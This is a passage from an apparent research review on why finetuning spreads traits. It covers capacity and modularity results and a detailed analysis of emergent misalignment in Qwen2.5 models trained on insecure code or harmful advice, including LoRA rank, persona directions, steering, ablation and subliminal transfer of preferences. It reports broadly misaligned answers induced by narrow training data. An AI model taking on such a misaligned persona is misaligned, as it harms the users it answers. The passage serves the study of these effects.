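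*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) presents a more serious difficulty for this explanation. Wen, Wu and colleagues took OLMo 3 checkpoints from different points in pretraining and finetuned each on the same insecure code. Some became more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely, and the effect changed sign repeatedly as pretraining went on. The pretraining data were in random order, so the text's association between insecure code and malice could hardly have reversed each time.

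For finetuning to couple two behaviours that the data associate, the model must therefore also connect them when finetuning begins. Wen and colleagues suggest that the representations behind such connections can break and recover during pretraining, and they found a similar instability in a test without finetuning. They showed the 32-billion-parameter model about a hundred facts about Hitler without naming him. From about two trillion tokens of pretraining onwards, it could name him around 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions that depended on his identity ranged from 20% to 95% between neighbouring checkpoints.

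This could save the persona account, but only if the account can also predict which copies will become misaligned. Researchers would have to measure, before finetuning, how strongly each copy associates insecure code with a malicious author. Only copies with a strong association should become more misaligned after finetuning. If the measured association failed to predict the direction of the change, the persona account would describe the finetuned model's behaviour without explaining it.

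Even a successful test would not show that associations in pretraining data explain all entanglement. Long and Paulo made a model prefer elephants by choosing which random numbers it trained on. No kind of author in the pretraining text both writes those numbers and likes elephants, so that coupling must have come from the model's particular weights.

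## When capacity separates tasks in networks trained from scratch

A pretrained model already contains couplings, like the ones Long and Paulo exploited. Researchers who train a small network from scratch can choose its width, data and training penalties, so they can test whether more capacity lets it keep its tasks separate. Even when a network has enough capacity for a separate solution, training may not find one. The classifiers that learned digits from noise had enough, since Kitkana and Arora reached a separate solution by altering each training step, but ordinary gradient descent did not find it.

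### Two tasks in one shared layer

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out how wide a shared layer must be for each task to have its own solution. In their simplest network, a shared matrix B turns an input into r numbers, where r is the layer's width. Each of k tasks has its own list of r weights, Aᵢ, which turns those numbers into an answer. The network is linear, so its overall weights for task i are BAᵢ. θᵢ denotes the weights that would fit task i best on its own.

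If r is at least k, the network can have BAᵢ = θᵢ for every task at once. With two tasks and a width of 2, the columns of B can be θ₁ and θ₂, with A₁ = (1, 0) and A₂ = (0, 1). Each task gets the weights that training on it alone would produce, so training the tasks together neither helps nor harms them. Wu, Zhang and Ré describe this as an absence of transfer and consider it a drawback when a task has little data and could have benefited from the others.

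With a width of 1, B is a single column and each Aᵢ is a single number, so both tasks have to use multiples of the same weights. The network can still fit both tasks exactly if θ₁ and θ₂ lie along the same line. Suppose instead that θ₁ = (1, 0) and θ₂ = (0, 1), and that each task's training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If B points along θ₁, the smallest squared errors are 0 on the first task and 1 on the second. If B points halfway between θ₁ and θ₂, they are 0.5 on each task. With the best choice of A₁ and A₂, the total is 1 whatever direction B takes. For k perpendicular tasks of this kind and a width r ≤ k, the smallest total error is k − r.

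A solution with no transfer between tasks may still not be separate, because transfer concerns only the answers that the weights produce. The columns of B could instead be θ₁ and θ₂ − θ₁, with A₁ = (1, 0) and A₂ = (1, 1). The second task's weights are then θ₁ + (θ₂ − θ₁) = θ₂, so the loss is the same. But further training on the first task now changes the first column of B, which the second task also uses, so the second task's weights shift by the same amount.

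The arrangement training reaches depends on what else it favours. Weight decay favours the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. In that fit, the inner products between the lists Aᵢ form the matrix square root of the inner products between the θᵢ. If θ₁ and θ₂ are perpendicular, so are A₁ and A₂, and a training step on one task's shared weights does not affect the other task. If θ₁ and θ₂ have the same length and are 60 degrees apart, the step moves the second task 27% as far as the first. This calculation does not depend on the layer's width, so the effect on the second task would be the same at width 2,000 as at width 2.

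The capacity argument also works with ReLU units. If the shared layer is as wide as all the single-task networks combined, they fit into it side by side.

Wu, Zhang and Ré also trained a recurrent network on six text-classification tasks, varying the width of its shared module from 5 to 500 units. Average accuracy was highest, at 85.1%, with 100 units. Six separate networks with a combined width of 1,205 units averaged 82.6%. The gain came from two film-review datasets, one of which takes its sentences from the other, so the shared network may have seen some test sentences in training. On the other four tasks, sharing lowered average accuracy slightly, from 84.3% to 83.5%. We also can't tell from accuracy whether the wider modules kept the tasks in separate weights.

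### Sharing a limited budget of information

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, derives a similar limit for any shared representation, linear or not, by counting bits instead of directions. Let Z be the representation, Yₜ the correct label for task t, and I(Z; Yₜ) the number of bits that Z carries about that label. If Z can carry at most C bits about the input, then

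Σₜ I(Z; Yₜ) ≤ C + TC.

TC is the total correlation of the labels, which measures how redundant they are. It equals the sum of their individual entropies minus their joint entropy.

A representation with a budget C of one bit can fully predict two yes-or-no labels, each equally likely to be yes or no, if the labels always agree, because the same bit determines both. TC is then 1. If the labels are unrelated, TC is 0 and the representation can predict either one label fully or both in part. T unrelated tasks that each need b bits therefore require a budget of T × b bits, so a representation with a fixed budget must eventually do worse on some of its tasks as trainers add more.

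Khan also derives a rule for when to split the tasks into groups, each with its own representation. Let Δ be the total correlation that remains among the labels once Z is known. Splitting the tasks lowers the sum of the Δs, but the groups can no longer share what their labels have in common. If the shared and split designs both use their whole budget to predict labels, splitting helps if and only if the reduction in Δ is larger than the total correlation between groups.

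To test the rule, Khan finetuned BERT, a small pretrained language model, to detect 12 emotions in text. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. A single shared LoRA update scored 0.744 at a total rank of 4, 0.596 at 24 and 0.682 at 32. When Khan split the rank among groups of emotions with similar gradients, the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 at every rank from 8 upwards. A larger update can do anything a smaller one can, so the shared update's lower scores at higher ranks can't be due to a lack of capacity, and training evidently failed to use the extra capacity. On eight more varied language tasks, splitting the rank this way raised the average score only from about 0.71 to about 0.72.

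Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, looked for the width at which two tasks stop getting in each other's way. Their inputs are four random bits, X₁ to X₄. Two of the tasks use the first half of the input: report X₁, or report whether X₁ and X₂ differ. The other two do the same with X₃ and X₄. The researchers trained a separate small network on each pairing of a task from the first half with a task from the second, so four networks in all. They scored every answer as +1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and averaged the product of the two scores to get a number Eᵢⱼ for each pairing. Then they calculated

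S = E₁₁ + E₁₂ + E₂₁ − E₂₂,

where E₂₂ comes from the pairing of the two harder tasks.

The formula comes from Bell's theorem in quantum physics, but the networks involve no quantum effects. If a task's scores (A₁ or A₂ for the first half, B₁ or B₂ for the second) do not depend on which partner it trained with, then S is the average of A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂). Since every score is +1 or −1, one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2, so S cannot exceed 2. If S does exceed 2, at least one task's answers changed with its partner.

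With three hidden neurons, S averaged 2.31 over 100 runs. The networks could do an easy task alongside any other but often failed when both tasks were hard. S fell to 2.04 with four neurons and 2.01 with five. With seven or more, S was exactly 2 and every answer was correct. In a larger network that read pairs of handwritten digits, S peaked at 2.96 and also returned to 2 as the researchers widened the network. In finetuning experiments on BERT and Qwen3-8B, the peaks were smaller when the researchers varied the tasks.

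S is a reasonable indicator of too little capacity, but its return to 2 is weak evidence that the tasks have separated. Once a network answers everything correctly, every E is 1 and S is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, whether or not the tasks share neurons. Low values are also ambiguous, since S was 1.74 with two neurons, when the networks were still failing at several tasks. The two tasks' gradients still partly opposed each other, on average, at widths where S had returned to 2.

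### When separate neurons cost less

In the linear example, two arrangements with the same loss differed only in whether they tied the tasks together. Separation therefore needs an additional penalty that is higher when tasks are mixed. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with two constraints modelled on the brain. Neurons can't have negative activity, and training penalizes energy use, measured by squared activity and squared weights. Artificial networks often have rough equivalents in ReLU units and weight decay.

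Suppose such a network has to represent a message's formality and its length. Both range from −1 to 1, average zero, and are uncorrelated. The network could use one neuron for each property. Since activity can't be negative, each neuron has to add a constant of 1, and the two constants add 1² + 1² = 2 to the average energy. The network could instead use a neuron whose activity is formality plus length plus a constant b. The variation in formality and length uses the same energy either way, so the options differ only in the energy their constants add.

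If the data include a message that is as short and as informal as possible, the sum reaches −2. The mixed neuron then needs a constant of b = 2, which adds 4 to the energy, so separate neurons use less energy. If no message is both very short and very informal, so that the sum never falls below −1.2, a constant of 1.2 is enough. This adds only 1.44, so mixing uses less energy. The two solutions use equal energy when the constant is √2, or about 1.41.

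Dorrell and colleagues prove the general version for a linear network that has to recover all its variables exactly and has more neurons than variables. Centre each variable sⱼ on zero, and choose its sign so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. In the most economical network, every neuron responds to at most one variable if and only if

(min w·s)² + Σⱼ≠ₗ wⱼwₗ⟨sⱼsₗ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

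for every way w of mixing two or more variables. The minima are over the data and ⟨sⱼsₗ⟩ is an average over the data. If any mixture breaks the inequality, the best network contains some mixed neurons.

The variables do not need to be independent. Formality and length could be strongly correlated, and the network would still separate them as long as every combination of their extremes appeared somewhere in the data. The relative strength of the penalties on weights and activity does not matter either. The only requirement on width is that the network has more neurons than there are variables.

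Nonlinear networks followed the same pattern. In one experiment, a network received an image with one lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and where in that region it was. When training included every combination of region and position, different neurons handled the two answers, but only if the network had the two constraints. Neurons mixed the answers when training left out combinations of extreme values, but not when it left out those along the diagonal. Correlating region and position while keeping every combination caused less mixing than removing the extreme combinations. The theory exaggerates the importance of rare cases because it requires perfect accuracy. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed the network some errors, it ignored very improbable combinations.

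*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) used noise to produce a similar penalty. The network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and had to compute four unrelated functions, each of a single input. It had more than enough units for four separate channels, but with ordinary training it mixed the inputs and then undid the mixing.

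Adding random noise of a constant size to the neurons during training made no difference. Noise that grew with a neuron's activity split the connections into four groups, one for each function. In a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an expected error of

σ² Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ² |hⱼ|^α,

where hⱼ is the activity of hidden neuron j and Wᵢⱼ is the weight from it to output i. The strength of the noise is σ, and α controls how quickly its variance grows with activity. When α is 0, the activity drops out and the expression becomes ordinary weight decay on the output weights. Rotating the hidden activations, and so mixing the inputs, leaves it unchanged. When α is 1 or 2, mixing can raise the cost. Qian and colleagues also got separate channels with no noise at all, by adding a multilayer version of this expression to the loss. Dropout, a common method that switches neurons off at random during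 training, worked too, because the disturbance it causes also grows with activity.

A mixed network can compute its first output as f₁(x₁) + g(x₂, x₃, x₄), where the parts of g cancel to zero. While the cancellation is exact, g does not affect the loss, but noise disrupts the cancellation, so the irrelevant inputs cause errors. However, the method required ReLU-like units, and stronger noise separated the channels further but reduced accuracy. The number of training examples required also grew exponentially with the number of functions, because the network needs nearby examples in every direction to learn that x₂ has no effect on the first output.

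Extra width should therefore separate two tasks if the narrower layer was too small to hold both solutions, if the data include combinations of the extreme values of what the tasks depend on, and if training penalizes mixing. Adding width satisfies only the first condition. Narrow finetuning data usually fail the second, however wide the model is. The insecure-code examples never show the same flawed code from both a hostile author and a friendly one, so the model can't learn from them to separate the code from the author's attitude.

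### Low loss without separation

Kumar and colleagues propose that networks trained towards a fixed goal tend to have what they call fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured when the network handles one idea, such as addition, with several disconnected mechanisms. It is entangled when mechanisms that should be independent affect one another. If they are right, lowering the loss does not by itself fix either problem.

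Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull and showed that training can miss an orderly solution even when the network has room for it. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and gives its colour, so any neuron's activity across all the pixels is itself a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures are symmetrical from the early layers onwards, and some correspond to the eyes or the mouth. The second network has the same architecture, so an orderly solution would fit in it too, but it was trained by gradient descent from random weights. Its pictures are an irregular patchwork until the final layer, where the symmetrical skull appears. The researchers also checked that the disorder was not just an effect of looking at single neurons, by examining other directions in the activations and the weights.

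They suspect the order of learning makes the difference. The evolved network's ancestors drew symmetrical shapes first, then something like a face, and only later a skull, so the later features could build on the symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted to the finished picture from the start. The problem may come more from training toward a fixed target than from gradient descent itself. When earlier researchers used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm to reproduce finished images, the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals.

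A tiny network fitted to one image may be a poor guide to language models. Its training data contain only one skull, so no example shows the mouth changing while the eyes stay the same. Dorrell and colleagues' result suggests that such data do little to make a network separate the two. In a training set of millions of faces, the mouth and eyes would vary separately. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on many skulls would produce an orderly network or only a more accurate disorderly one.

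Their examples from large models don't settle this either. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but it may have either a single mechanism for adding or several that now cover more cases. The example also concerns a skill that GPT-3 failed to share across similar problems, whereas the side effects of finetuning come from sharing too much between different behaviours.

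A group that includes two of the same researchers has since published a method for training networks towards more regular representations. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) add a second network, an autoencoder they call a unified factored organizer, which learns to compress and rebuild the main network's activations. The main network is trained both to do its task and to produce activations that the autoencoder can rebuild well. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this penalises irregular ones.

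With this penalty, a network trained to draw a butterfly had neurons whose activity followed the butterfly's shape and symmetry much more closely than those of an ordinary network, although the two networks drew nearly identical images. The researchers also trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on division modulo 97. Such networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones. With weight decay alone, a typical run needed about 79,000 steps to solve new problems. Adding the best version of the penalty cut the steps about twelvefold, and without weight decay it cut them more than a hundredfold. These counts exclude the training that the autoencoder also needs.

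The butterfly result weakens the view that only an open-ended search can reach an orderly solution, because gradient descent got much closer to one when the loss rewarded order. The division result shows that the penalty helps a network learn a general rule, but it doesn't test separation, which would require changing one skill and measuring the effect on another.

### Trying to prune skills apart

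Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, came closer to such a test by trying to keep one skill in a trained network and remove another. Their networks learned to compute whether the number of ones among selected input bits was odd or even. Each of six control bits, when on, selected three input bits. When several control bits were on, the network had to count the ones among all the selected bits.

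The researchers trained networks on two families of these problems. In the first family, either one or all three of control bits 0, 1 and 2 were on. The second family used control bits 3, 4 and 5 in the same way. The two families counted different bits, so a network could have handled them completely separately. The researchers then removed the neurons that mattered least to the hardest problem in the first family, and briefly retrained the network on that problem to repair the damage. Even after they had removed as many neurons as they could without losing that skill, a little training often recovered some of the network's ability on the hardest problem in the second family.

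The result varied widely with the random starting weights and the network's width. In some networks, pruning for one skill permanently removed the other. Chance therefore partly determines how much two skills share neurons, much as in Lecomte and colleagues' work on accidental sharing. Pruning is also a crude test of entanglement, because skills that share neurons can still depend on perpendicular directions.

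A penalty made the skills much easier to separate. Michaud and colleagues trained the finished network further on the skill they wanted to keep, and added

λ Σ_g √(Σᵢ θᵢ²)

to the loss, where each group g contains all the weights into and out of one neuron and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike weight decay, this expression favours switching off whole neurons over shrinking all of them a little. The network became sparse, the researchers could prune it further, and the unwanted skill did not come back with retraining. But the second skill no longer counted towards the loss during this stage, so the experiment shows how to discard a skill and not how to keep two skills in separate neurons.

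Some sharing is also necessary for learning. In another experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on a problem that required counting 16 bits. None of 40 networks learned the problem from two billion examples of it alone. When the training data also included four simpler problems, each using four of the same bits, 27 of 40 networks learned it. The simpler skills seem to have served as parts of the harder one, and in a network built that way, changing a simpler skill also affects the harder one.

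## Finetuning capacity and emergent misalignment

Researchers can vary a pretrained model's capacity by changing the LoRA rank while keeping the starting weights and training data the same. Drake and Eberstadt used this method for the most direct test so far of whether extra capacity lets a language model learn a narrow skill without a broad trait. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, it gave fewer misaligned answers at higher ranks. But smaller models did not show this pattern, and full finetuning on bad medical advice still caused substantial misalignment.

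### Insecure code at four ranks

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples from the original experiment, with 6,000 secure-code examples as a control. They sampled 800 answers to the usual eight open-ended questions. They kept the original thresholds for alignment and coherence, but calculated misalignment rates as a share of all answers instead of only the coherent ones, which makes their rates somewhat lower. As a check, they repeated the original recipe on the coding version of the model. Of its coherent answers, 6.6% were misaligned, compared with the 4.7% that Betley and colleagues reported.

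| Finetuning on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Misaligned among coherent prose answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |
| Full finetuning (separate runs) | 0.1% | at most 1.6% | 9.9% | 59% |

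The fall from about 83 misaligned answers at rank 1 to about 10 at rank 64 is too large to be sampling noise. But each rank had only one training run, and results vary between runs. Four other runs at rank 32 averaged 3.4%, and one LoRA run gave a single misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers. The order of neighbouring ranks is therefore uncertain, and the peak at rank 1 needs to be replicated. The difference between LoRA and full finetuning is better supported, because fully finetuned models stayed near zero in four runs and across a range of learning rates and training lengths. The difference also appeared in the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant (1.84% with LoRA and 0.06% with full finetuning).

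Models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which could hide a hostile character. This doesn't seem to explain the drop in misalignment, which also occurred among prose answers. Drake and Eberstadt also asked a fully finetuned coding model to reason before answering, which raised the share of prose answers from 26% to 88%. Only 2 of its 114 coherent prose answers were misaligned.

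Finetuning Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on insecure code caused misalignment in at most about 2% of answers at any rank. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the effect appears abruptly between 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exact threshold probably depends on the set-up, because Nadaf measured up to 5.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

### Why a low rank might favour a broad trait

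Drake and Eberstadt propose that a low-rank update has too little freedom to build a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code. Training therefore strengthens the misaligned persona direction that the model already has, because doing so makes insecure code somewhat more likely.

The form of a LoRA update suggests how this could happen. A rank-1 update can move a layer's output along only one direction, so it can't use one direction for requests about databases and another for requests about file permissions. The most useful single direction may be one that makes many kinds of flaw a little more likely, and a direction that represents a reckless or malicious author could do that. A rank-64 update can move the output in different directions for different requests.

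Thinking Machines found that LoRA can fit small datasets as well as full finetuning does, so a simple shortage of parameters is a less likely explanation. A low-rank update may well be able to fit a separate solution. If so, the rank affects which solution training finds.

Full finetuning also behaves differently from LoRA at a very high rank. The cosine between the overall change in activations and the persona direction was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full finetuning. Full finetuning could have made any change that LoRA made, but it moved the model away from the persona direction. Full finetuning on secure code did the same, with an average cosine of −0.065 over four runs, compared with −0.073 for insecure code. Moving away from the persona therefore seems to be a general effect of full finetuning on this model, and is not evidence of a separate mechanism for insecure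 code.

### Whether the models learned the skill

A model has separated the skill from the trait only if it learned the skill. Drake and Eberstadt say that the narrow skill grew with rank and that the fully finetuned model learned it early and then strengthened it. Their evidence is weak, because the secure-code control ended training with nearly as much insecure code (9.7%) as the model trained on insecure code (10.8%). At step 123, the control had more (17.2% against 10.6%). The code's average security score differed in the expected direction, but by the end the two scores were close, at 32 and 37.

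The rate of insecure code probably depends partly on how often a model answers in code. If so, the rate's uneven rise with rank is weak evidence of how well each model learned the skill.

The training loss at each rank would be more informative, but Drake and Eberstadt do not report it. In LoRA experiments on several harmful datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. In one set of runs on risky financial advice, the correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful topics. If the higher-rank models fitted the insecure code better, we would therefore expect them to be more misaligned, and the observed fall in misalignment would be good evidence that capacity matters. If they fitted it less well, perhaps because the training settings suited low ranks better, the fall might only reflect weaker training.

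Gemma-2 27B is a clearer case of separation. When Drake and Eberstadt tested it on coding requests, it wrote insecure code about 21% of the time after training on the insecure examples and 10% after training on the secure ones. Its rate of misaligned answers to other questions rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, a difference that chance could explain.

### Bad advice under full finetuning

Drake and Eberstadt call insecure code a covert training set because nothing in its text is obviously harmful. Bad medical advice is overt, since a reader can see that following it would hurt someone. After full finetuning on 7,049 examples of such advice, the 32-billion-parameter assistant gave misaligned answers 22.1% of the time, compared with 1.0% after training on good medical advice. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the bad advice gave misaligned answers about 24% of the time.

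Changing every weight did not keep bad medical advice separate from the broader trait. To find out why it had kept insecure code separate, Drake and Eberstadt measured whether the persona helps a model fit the training answers.

They added a small multiple α of the persona direction p to the activations h, giving h + αp, and recorded the loss L on the training answers. The slope dL/dα at α = 0 is negative if a small move towards the persona makes those answers more likely. Before finetuning, the slope was −0.52 for insecure code, −0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction. This supports the claim that strengthening the persona is a shortcut. (According to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo and colleagues (2026) hold that broad misalignment is the lower-loss solution.)

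However, the persona direction lowered the loss on secure code about 70% as steeply as on insecure code, yet LoRA training on secure code hardly moved the model towards the persona. A negative initial slope is therefore not enough to predict the side effect. The direction may include something unrelated to malice, such as a blunt style, that makes a bare block of code more likely. Only the difference between the two slopes, about 0.15, is specific to insecure code.

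After full finetuning on insecure code, the slope was −0.004, and moving either way along the persona direction changed the loss by at most 0.01. Drake and Eberstadt infer that the model had built a dedicated mechanism for the task, so the persona no longer helped. Slopes should shrink in any successful training run, because training works by using up the easy ways to lower the loss. But they remained much larger after full finetuning on overt data:

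| Training data | Rated explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers after full finetuning | Size of the loss slope after full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

(The misalignment rates are averages of the base model and the assistant.)

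Ranking the four datasets by slope gives the same order as ranking them by the misalignment they caused, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. Researchers can measure these slopes only after finetuning is finished, so they cannot yet use them to forecast misalignment. The method also failed on the 7-billion-parameter model, where the slope after medical training was only 0.013 although about a quarter of the model's answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt warn that slopes from models of different sizes are not in comparable units.

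### Distance times capacity

Drake and Eberstadt combine these results into a rule they call distance times capacity. Distance is how far the natural solution to the training task lies from the part of the model's representations associated with broad misalignment. Capacity is how much freedom the finetuning method allows, from rank-1 LoRA to full finetuning.

Insecure code appears to lie far from broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B. Full finetuning can learn it separately, while low-rank LoRA learns it through a broadly misaligned persona. Bad medical advice appears to lie nearer, so learning it leads to broad misalignment with either method. If this explanation is right, covertly harmful data is riskiest with low-rank LoRA, which is also the method most people can afford for a large model.

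Drake and Eberstadt had not trained a model on medical advice with LoRA when they proposed the rule. Askin and colleagues did so, using rank-32 LoRA on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. After training on harmful advice about medicine, finance or sport, Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned responses to an average of 59.6% of prompts covering those three subjects and four kinds of request. This matches the rule's prediction, although the prompts were closer to the training data than the usual eight questions.

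The same work suggests a simpler reason why training on bad medical advice has broader effects than training on insecure code. Askin and colleagues varied the subject of the training data separately from the task, such as giving advice or summarising a text. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. Several of the eight standard questions ask for advice, for example about making money or relieving boredom, so they match the task in the medical data but not the one in the code data. Testing models trained on each dataset with both coding requests and requests for advice would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of questions.

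### Explanations that Drake and Eberstadt tested

Drake and Eberstadt had the training answers rated for how explicit their harm was, and datasets with higher ratings did not consistently cause more misalignment. The sports advice was the most explicit but caused less than a third as much misalignment as the medical advice. With only four datasets, explicitness could still matter up to a point, since insecure code had the lowest rating and caused almost no misalignment.

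Another possibility is that full finetuning keeps insecure code separate because it changes the weights by a larger amount. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt added a penalty λ|θ − θ₀|² to the loss, where θ is the list of current weights and θ₀ the list of starting weights:

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Misaligned answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
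| 0.0001 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | 0.0% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0.0% | 99% |

Using a penalty to make the change smaller did not produce the misalignment seen with LoRA. The models with the two strongest penalties are weak evidence, because they wrote no insecure code and may have learned very little. The model with the weakest penalty is better evidence, because it wrote insecure code about as often as the rank-1 LoRA model but gave misaligned answers less than a tenth as often.

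There is good evidence, though from only one training run, that full finetuning did not strengthen the persona early in training and suppress it later. Drake and Eberstadt tested eight checkpoints and never found more than 0.75% misaligned answers, even at step 11, when only 159 of 800 answers were code. They also rebuilt the model using only the largest components of its weight change. If later, smaller changes had been hiding the persona, leaving them out should have revealed it. The rebuilt model still moved away from the persona, with a cosine of −0.12 for the single largest component, compared with −0.08 for the whole change and +0.14 for rank-32 LoRA.

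### Steering away from the persona during training

Drake and Eberstadt found that pushing a model away from the persona during training increased misalignment, although this should reduce it if the persona is the cause. They subtracted the persona direction from the 7-billion-parameter model's activations while fully finetuning it on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50% on average, with an increase in all three training runs. Subtracting random directions instead gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%.

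The likely explanation is the reverse of preventative steering: the weights compensate for what the researchers subtract by pushing harder towards the persona, and that extra push remains when the subtraction stops.

Preventative steering may also explain a result from Drake and Eberstadt. When they steered a model towards the persona while training it on insecure code, it became no more misaligned than when they steered it in a random direction. If the added vector already supplies the persona while the model trains, the weights need not change to produce it, so little misalignment should remain once the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt instead take the result to mean that broad misalignment depends on more than movement along one direction.

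Removing the persona worked better for insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt ablated the persona direction from the later layers of the 32-billion-parameter model during rank-32 LoRA training, then evaluated the model without the ablation. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they ablated a random direction. The model kept most of its tendency to write insecure code (8.0%, against 10.4% with the random direction). This suggests that LoRA can learn much of the narrow behaviour separately when the persona direction is unavailable during training.

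Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the persona helps with covert data but can backfire with overt data. But their two experiments also differed in model size, finetuning method and, most importantly, the intervention. Steering subtracts a fixed amount of the persona, so the weights can compensate by producing more of it. Ablation removes however much the weights produce, so producing more has no effect in the ablated layers. When Nadaf ablated persona directions throughout training on openly harmful data, misalignment fell to zero. The type of intervention is therefore at least as likely as the type of data to explain why steering backfired.

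Ablating the persona direction from the finished 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction made almost no difference. Ablating the direction found in the insecure-code model did not help either. After a correction for the uneven spread of activations, the medical and insecure-code directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between different runs on insecure code. The two directions overlap somewhat, but training on bad medical advice doesn't simply switch on the same persona as training on insecure code.

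The direction can still cause misalignment by itself. When Drake and Eberstadt took it from finetuned models and added it to a model that shared only their pretraining, an average of 2.8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions.

Inoculation prompting had the largest effect on LoRA training with insecure code. Presenting the examples as a legitimate security exercise reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero in the assistant and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. But the insecure share of the assistant's coherent code also fell, from 27.8% to 9.7%. Inoculation therefore reduced insecure coding as well as misalignment, which would be expected if the prompt left less for training to change.

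### GPT-4o and the problem of measuring distance

OpenAI's researchers found that full finetuning on insecure code misaligns GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt hypothesize that insecure code may lie closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5-32B, but they cannot check this because they have no access to GPT-4o's activations.

The suggestion shows how easily the rule could fit any result, since the data can be called near whenever full finetuning causes misalignment and far whenever it doesn't. Researchers can test the rule only if they measure distance before finetuning. Drake and Eberstadt tried to do so from the model's representations, but their measure barely distinguished medical advice from insecure code (the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.0002 to 0.036). They rely instead on the loss slopes, which measure whether the persona helps with the task rather than how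 far away the data is.

Nearly all the evidence for the rule comes from Qwen2.5 models. The rank comparison, the test of update size and the loss slopes are each based on one training run per condition. The difference between LoRA and full finetuning on insecure code is well supported for Qwen2.5-32B, but the rule meant to explain it is still a conjecture.

### Rank in other experiments

With openly harmful advice, LoRA rank seems to matter much less. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, once with a single rank-1 update and once with rank-32 updates to every targeted matrix. Both made the model misaligned, with similar results. The comparison doesn't isolate rank, because the learning rate, the scaling of the updates and the number of matrices also differed. But it shows that openly harmful advice can cause broad misalignment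 with very little capacity and that much more capacity does not prevent it.

This is compatible with the distance-times-capacity rule, which predicts that nearby data will cause misalignment at any rank. It also limits the rule's practical value, because raising the rank would not protect against such data.

Subliminal learning gives some independent support for the effect of rank on covert data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) chose the best learning rate for each rank and found that transfer of a teacher's preference fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. Full finetuning did not transfer the preference at all with the amount of data used. Nief and colleagues had found a less regular pattern. The 2026 paper also tested two related ways of passing on a preference through training data. LoRA again transferred more than full finetuning, but the trend across ranks was weaker,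 and for some preferences transfer stayed roughly flat.

A higher rank does not always protect a model's other behaviour. *GAIN* (2026) measured forgetting by training a language model on eight kinds of text in turn. With LoRA on one type of attention matrix, performance on the earlier texts worsened by 12.2% at rank 1, 11.7% at rank 8 and 13.3% at rank 16. With LoRA on all four types, it worsened by 21.6% at rank 8 and 27.4% at rank 16. Extra capacity in the update may therefore reduce the spread of a trait from covert data without reducing forgetting, and may even increase forgetting.

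## Predicting the side effects of finetuning

Drake and Eberstadt's loss slopes ranked four datasets by the misalignment they caused, but only after the finetuning was over. A developer would rather know the side effects before paying for a run, or at least before releasing the model. In 2026, several groups tried to forecast them. Their results also test the explanations of entanglement, because a correct explanation should help predict which behaviours will change.

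### What a forecast has to do

A forecaster uses the model, the training method and the dataset (or sometimes only the name of the trait that the data demonstrate) to estimate how much finetuning will change some other behaviour. Some methods need only the data and the model before finetuning. Others also need results from finetuning a different model on the same data, or the same model on different data. A few need measurements from the finetuned model itself, which come too late to decide whether to do the run but can still show where to look for problems.

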